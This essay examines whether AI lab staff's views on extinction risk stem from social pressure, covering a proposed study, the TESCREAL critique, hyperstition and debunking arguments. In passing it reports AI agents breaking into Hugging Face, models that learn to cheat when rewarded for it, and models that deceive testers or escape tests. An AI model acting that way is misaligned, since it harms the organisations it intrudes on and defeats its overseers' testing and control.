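People who worry about the dangers of AI may prefer to work at Anthropic. Colleagues there may also persuade one another, or signing may be safer at a company whose leaders talk openly about the dangers. In that last case, Anthropic's staff could estimate the risk to be the same as Google's staff do, tolerate it equally, and still sign more often. Nearly a quarter of all the signatures were anonymous, which suggests that many people thought signing under their own names would hurt them in some way.

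### A study that could settle it

A better study would start before anyone joined a lab. Researchers could recruit several thousand first-year doctoral students in machine learning, before most had moved into a group house or taken an internship, and question them every six months for about five years. They would keep following students who turned down lab jobs or who took them and later resigned.

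Each questionnaire would separately measure students' risk estimates, their tolerance for risk and their conduct. Students would estimate the chance that humans permanently lose control of their future by a certain date, without saying whether that would be bad. They would also name the largest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for a benefit such as a cure for most diseases. The investigators would record conduct such as job changes, resignations and signatures on public statements, and would ask students who their friends were and how many shares they held.

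The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the investigators would find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Future lab staff already differ from their classmates, and the gap stays the same after they join |
| Influence | New staff move towards the views of the team they join |
| Shared events | Lab staff and outsiders change their views at the same time |
| Departure | Staff rarely change their minds, but those with one view leave more often |
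| Silence | Anonymous answers stay the same while public statements change |

Comparing people who join with people who don't would partly solve the problem. Suppose students who take lab jobs lower their average estimate from 15 to 11 per cent over two years, while similar students who declined offers go from 15 to 14. The labs would seem to have lowered the estimate by three points, but the students who declined may have sensed their worries growing. Shalizi and Thomas's objection applies again, since an unmeasured trait could explain both the choice of job and the change of view.

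Random assignment can separate the influence of peers from people's tendency to choose peers like themselves. The economist Bruce Sacerdote used it in a 2001 study of Dartmouth College, which assigned first-year students to rooms more or less at random. Roommates affected one another's grades and decisions to join fraternities, but not their choice of degree subject.

A fellowship with 200 suitable applicants for 100 places could similarly draw lots. A lab could assign new staff at random among teams that need the same skills, and investigators could then check whether people placed with worried colleagues became more worried. If individual changes in the estimate have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of three points, so several labs or several years of recruits would have to take part.

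The effect of money would need a separate test. Employees usually receive their shares on dates fixed in advance, so investigators could compare resignations and anonymous risk estimates just before and after those dates. If resignations jump after people receive their shares but their risk estimates stay the same, the shares had been keeping them in their jobs without changing their beliefs.

The companies might refuse to cooperate, and employees might not trust a promise of anonymity. A fellowship lottery would measure only that fellowship's effect, which may differ from the effect of a lab, a spouse or ten years of socializing. Waiting five years for results would also be a long time for people who expect AGI sooner.

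Part of this work could begin now. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel again about a question first posed in the summer of 2025. The institute also has forecasts of catastrophe from just before the July break-in. If it asked for new ones and identified which experts work at frontier labs, it could see whether those experts' estimates had risen more than everyone else's. If outsiders' estimates had risen just as much, the break-in would be a better explanation than anything particular to life inside the labs.

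## Whether a social explanation discredits a view

If a study showed that lab staff pick up their views on AI's dangers from their colleagues, it would explain why they hold those views, but it would not show whether AI is dangerous. Critics on every side of the dispute tend to merge the two questions by describing where an opinion came from and leaving readers to conclude that it is wrong.

### One family of ideologies

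Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer the most ambitious account of this kind. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that seven movements form a single bundle, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. Besides rationalism and effective altruism, it contains:

- **Transhumanism**, the wish to re-engineer human beings with technology.
- **Extropianism**, the Californian movement from which organised transhumanism grew.
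- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that a burst of self-improving AI will transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, the hope of merging with machines and spreading through space.
- **Longtermism**, the view that our effect on the distant future matters most.

Gebru and Torres think the bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and is a large part of why companies are trying to build AGI.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes evidence from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. According to this account, the movements share origins, members, very rich supporters, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that technology will bring either paradise or doom. Some of the links are easy to confirm. Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nick Bostrom and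 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both did much to spread the fear of superintelligent AI, took part in the Extropians' online discussions, and Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong.

The acronym has no letter for e/acc, but Torres regards it as a variant of the bundle and its quarrel with effective altruism as a "family dispute". Torres writes in Truthdig that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, the two would be an inch apart, and both would be three feet from researchers who study the harm AI does now. Both movements want civilisation to grow and spread through space, and neither insists that civilisation's future members be biological. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has written that if future people live well enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, whereas Verdon would measure a civilisation by its energy use.

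In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. People inside the scene may not notice that outsiders find their shared assumptions strange.

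Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* encourages this mistake by defining a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven. A transhumanist who is also a cosmist and a rationalist who gives to malaria charities would both qualify, though they might share no beliefs.

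The bundle also can't explain why one member wants a ban and another wants no limits. It better explains why both consider AGI the most important subject in the world, although money is a rival explanation for that. Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits.

Some critics who like the thesis have dropped the acronym. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, reports that colleagues in civil society find the acronym off-putting, and writes of an "AI cult" instead. That phrase is easier to say, but it lumps people together even more and implies that nobody in the group has reasons worth answering.

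### A philosophical veneer

The technology writer Molly White thinks the philosophy matters much less than Gebru and Torres suppose. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that e/acc and effective altruism both use thin theories to justify the industry's old wish to get rich. Either can justify almost anything its followers already want to do. An effective altruist can take a well-paid job at an arms company in order to donate the salary, and order takeaways every night because she considers her time valuable. An accelerationist can call any product progress and any objection to it deadly. White adds that both movements take superhuman AI for granted, which draws attention away from underpaid data workers, biased software and artists whose work the companies use.

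She cites the £15 million manor near Oxford that effective altruists bought for conferences, and Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu. She asks where the billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided their own wealth was indefensible. She concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, which is hard to explain as a cover for greed.

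The business motive predicts conduct fairly well. Most of the large companies that SB 1047 would have regulated opposed it, regardless of what their leaders had said about safety. The motive is less useful for judging what people say. On White's account, a company is advertising both when it promises to cure every disease and when it warns of extinction. If the theory fits anything a company might say, a company's statements cannot be evidence for it. The motive also does not explain the fears of academics who own no shares in AI companies.

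### Counting sentences

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure what AI executives say. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He identified 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI, including the heads of the main labs and several venture capitalists. He chose the seven who had written most on the subject and analysed two texts by each, all published between 2017 and 2025, including Andreessen's two essays of 2023.

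He labelled sentences with codes such as "utopian future" or "progress driver". He then counted the codes per 1,000 words, gave double weight to the ones he considered central, and subtracted the sentences that went against the doctrine from those that supported it.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-perfect future with a claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, but each then justified them, played them down or proposed a technical remedy. The other, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged none. But the executives differed widely. A 2023 speech by Dario Amodei scored strongly against the doctrine, and an essay by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued for legal and political control of AI as well as technical safeguards.

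The scoring is biased toward finding techno-supremacy. A sentence that admits a risk subtracts one point, while a sentence that proposes a technical solution adds two. Someone who wrote five sentences per 1,000 words on how AI might kill everyone, and five on the research that could prevent it, would score plus five. Counting sentences can't establish whether this trust in technology is *excessive*, because that depends on whether the research would work.

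Pérez-Urbina also reports that five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if each author had been equally likely to move either way, five or more would have become more favourable about 23 per cent of the time. The occasion also matters, since Amodei's 2023 speech was about his company's safety policy and his much more hopeful 2024 essay was about what AI could do for the world. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that such differences may reflect the audience instead of a change of mind, and he describes his scores as a guide to closer reading, not as measures of belief. He reports no check by a second coder. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis are missing because they had published nothing long enough to include.

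### The charge against the safety community

Accelerationists give a similar account of their opponents, who share group houses, websites and a few large donors. Open Philanthropy alone has paid for a large part of the AI safety field. A safety researcher who decided that the danger was negligible would be putting her job at risk, and perhaps her friendships. Such a community could keep its members frightened for decades even if the evidence didn't support their fear.

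Verdon made this case in a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for Manifold, recorded at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue run by the team behind LessWrong. Verdon called the fear a "collective hallucination" of the Bay Area, whose residents he said "prompt each other" with the same gloomy message until they believe it. He said that every AI lab was a "doomer lab" when he arrived a little over three years earlier.

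That last claim is an exaggeration. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was one of the best-known sceptics about extinction from AI. The charge of insularity is also a little weaker because Verdon was attending a conference where founders, investors and professors mixed with people who fear AI. But people do have incentives to stay worried.

### Hyperstition

Verdon went further and accused people who predict disaster of helping to cause it. He used the word "hyperstition", which came from the Warwick collective around Nick Land in the 1990s. In an interview reproduced in Orphan Drift Archive's *Hyperstition*, Land defines it as the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". Unlike a superstition, which is merely false, a hyperstition becomes true because people act on it. Land's example is cyberspace, which began as an idea in science fiction and attracted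 investors who helped to build it. Martel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, considers the theory underdeveloped and the origin of the word uncertain.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to show how predicting an event can cause it. A sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so if customers hear that it is about to fail and all ask for their money at once, it fails. Warnings can also prevent what they predict, depending on how people respond. Warnings about the ozone layer led to bans on the gases that damaged it, which made the predicted harm less likely.

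Fear of AI has had both kinds of effect. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, warnings about superintelligence helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. His account is also some of the best evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim that ideas as well as money started the race.

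The problem also has a more literal version, because language models learn from what people write about AI. In a January 2026 paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues reported training several models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Models trained on more text about AI misbehaving were more likely to select harmful actions in tests. Extra text about AI behaving well cut the rate of harmful selections from 45 to 9 per cent. Developers choose what their models are trained on, so they could use this result without asking anyone to stop discussing the danger.

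Verdon went further and told Hsu that disaster would be much less likely if worried people stopped thinking about it. But fear is not the only source of danger. A model that learns to cheat because its training rewarded cheating will do so even if nobody wrote an essay predicting it, and engineers are unlikely to find a fault they never think about.

The argument also conflicts with Verdon's belief that nobody has the power to stop progress. If a few thousand anxious people in Berkeley can steer the world towards catastrophe by expecting it, people who want a slower and safer course should be able to steer it too.

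### What the safety side replies

The simplest reply is that the fear was not the scene's usual view at first. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode that traces the movement back to the Extropians of the 1980s, describes people who started as extreme optimists about technology and came to think that superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky set up his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and changed his mind over the next few years. Most of his friends at the time shared his earlier enthusiasm, so pressure to agree with them would have kept him an optimist.

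That helps explain how the belief started, but not why thousands of people hold it now. Someone who joined a Berkeley group house in 2022 found a community that already expected disaster.

The safety side can point out that its opponents have far more money. Leading the Future alone started with about $100 million, and the AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing. If funding corrupts judgement, it should affect people who argue for speed at least as much. This is a fair answer to anyone who suspects only one side of being swayed by money, though it doesn't make safety researchers any more reliable.

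Brennan replies that talk about ideology hides a disagreement about facts. People will put AI ahead of climate change if they think it might cause human extinction within 30 years, and won't otherwise, whatever they believe about posthumans. If Brennan is right, the disagreement has to be settled by studying AI systems, and knowing who attended which party helps very little.

### The debunking argument

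Behind these accusations is a pattern of reasoning that philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. People in a group hold a belief because of social pressure.
2. The pressure would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that they hold it gives no reason to think it true.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated this in 2006 with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your belief came from such a pill, you should stop relying on that belief until you had checked it. But Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, and reading a history book would give you a proper reason to believe it again.

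Declaring the belief false goes further than the argument's conclusion and commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon and bayeslord borrowed, was a committed eugenicist who devoted about a third of the book containing the theorem to human heredity and the decline of civilisations, but that doesn't make the theorem less sound. Similarly, the presence of eugenicists in transhumanism's history doesn't show that AGI is impossible, harmless or deadly. Gebru and Torres make a better argument, independent of that history, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because there is no fixed list of uses to test.

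A debunking argument can reduce or remove the weight of a researcher's worry as evidence of danger, but it gives an outsider no reason to go below their original estimate. In an invented example, an outsider puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and then learns that a researcher is worried. If 80 per cent of such researchers would worry when the danger was real and 20 per cent when it wasn't, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. If social pressure raises the second figure to 60 per cent, the estimate should rise only to about 13 per cent. If researchers would be equally likely to worry in both cases, it should stay at 10 per cent.

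The same reasoning applies to reassuring views. If investors would be calm about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their calm is no reason to lower the estimate of the risk. Verdon wanted an ideology in which engineers were heroes, but a wish to feel proud of one's work has no obvious connection with whether the work is safe. Critics of both camps have social circles too. Torres was once a longtermist and now writes for readers who dislike the movement. If having friends who share a belief were enough to discredit it, every opinion about AI would be discredited, including the opinion that other people are in a bubble.

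The argument therefore depends on the second step, which is usually true only to some degree. Cancer doctors form a close professional community, and colleagues would soon criticize a young doctor who denied that smoking causes cancer. That pressure doesn't discredit their view, because the profession formed it from studies that anyone can examine. A debunker has to show that the group would have ignored contrary evidence, which is much harder than showing that its members socialize with each other.

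### A warning from outside the scene

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an article in Science about machines that learn. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned to beat him. Wiener reasoned that such machines would act in ways their designers had not foreseen, and too fast for people to step in. He wrote that we had therefore better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. He imagined a machine that had learned to win war games and then, in a real war, won on points even though the nation did not survive.

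This is very close to the modern worry about alignment, and Wiener reached it some forty years before anyone founded an institute in California to study it. His opinion can't have come from having housemates in Berkeley, owning AI shares or receiving an Open Philanthropy grant. In September, Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, much as Andreessen would later compare AI to a toaster. Both sides of the argument are older than the Bay Area scene, so its social life can't be the whole explanation for either.

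Wiener's example shows that a person can arrive at the central concern by thinking about how machines pursue goals. He had never seen a modern AI system, and he gave no probability of extinction, so the example doesn't show that he was right.

Outsiders' agreement with a view is weaker evidence for it when they have been listening to insiders. Pérez-Urbina notes that in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Diplomats in Beijing and London don't share a social circle with Berkeley rationalists, but the British government had consulted the heads of the AI labs before it held the summit, so the declaration partly repeats the insiders' opinion.

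### Whose judgement to trust

An outsider weighing expert opinion should consider how independent the experts' judgements are, not just how many experts agree. If 100 people make unrelated errors, their average is far more reliable than a single guess. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they learned from the same sources and from each other, their average is only about as reliable as that of two independent people. The opinions of a hundred worried researchers in Berkeley may therefore add little evidence beyond those of the first few, and the same is true of a hundred optimistic founders in San Francisco.

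Opinions deserve extra weight when people express them against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and a safety researcher who reports that a feared behaviour did not appear weakens the case for her own field. But people have also given up a great deal for false beliefs, so sacrifice proves only that they are sincere. A record of accurate predictions is better evidence. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, but forecasters can predict what next year's models will do, including how often they will deceive their testers or escape from a test.

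A believer's motives matter less when there is independent evidence. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that fact doesn't depend on what anyone at Lighthaven thought. People still disagree about how relevant the incident is to the risk of extinction, but they can base their arguments on the record of what the agents did.

No such record can settle whether a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, or whether it matters that the future contains human beings. On such questions, a group's view may rest mostly on its shared assumptions, so the social critics' case is strongest there. The same is true of risk tolerance. A lab researcher may know better than almost anyone how likely a model is to escape control, but her willingness to accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction has no more authority than the view of a nurse in Ohio, who would face the same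 risk and whom the lab has not consulted.
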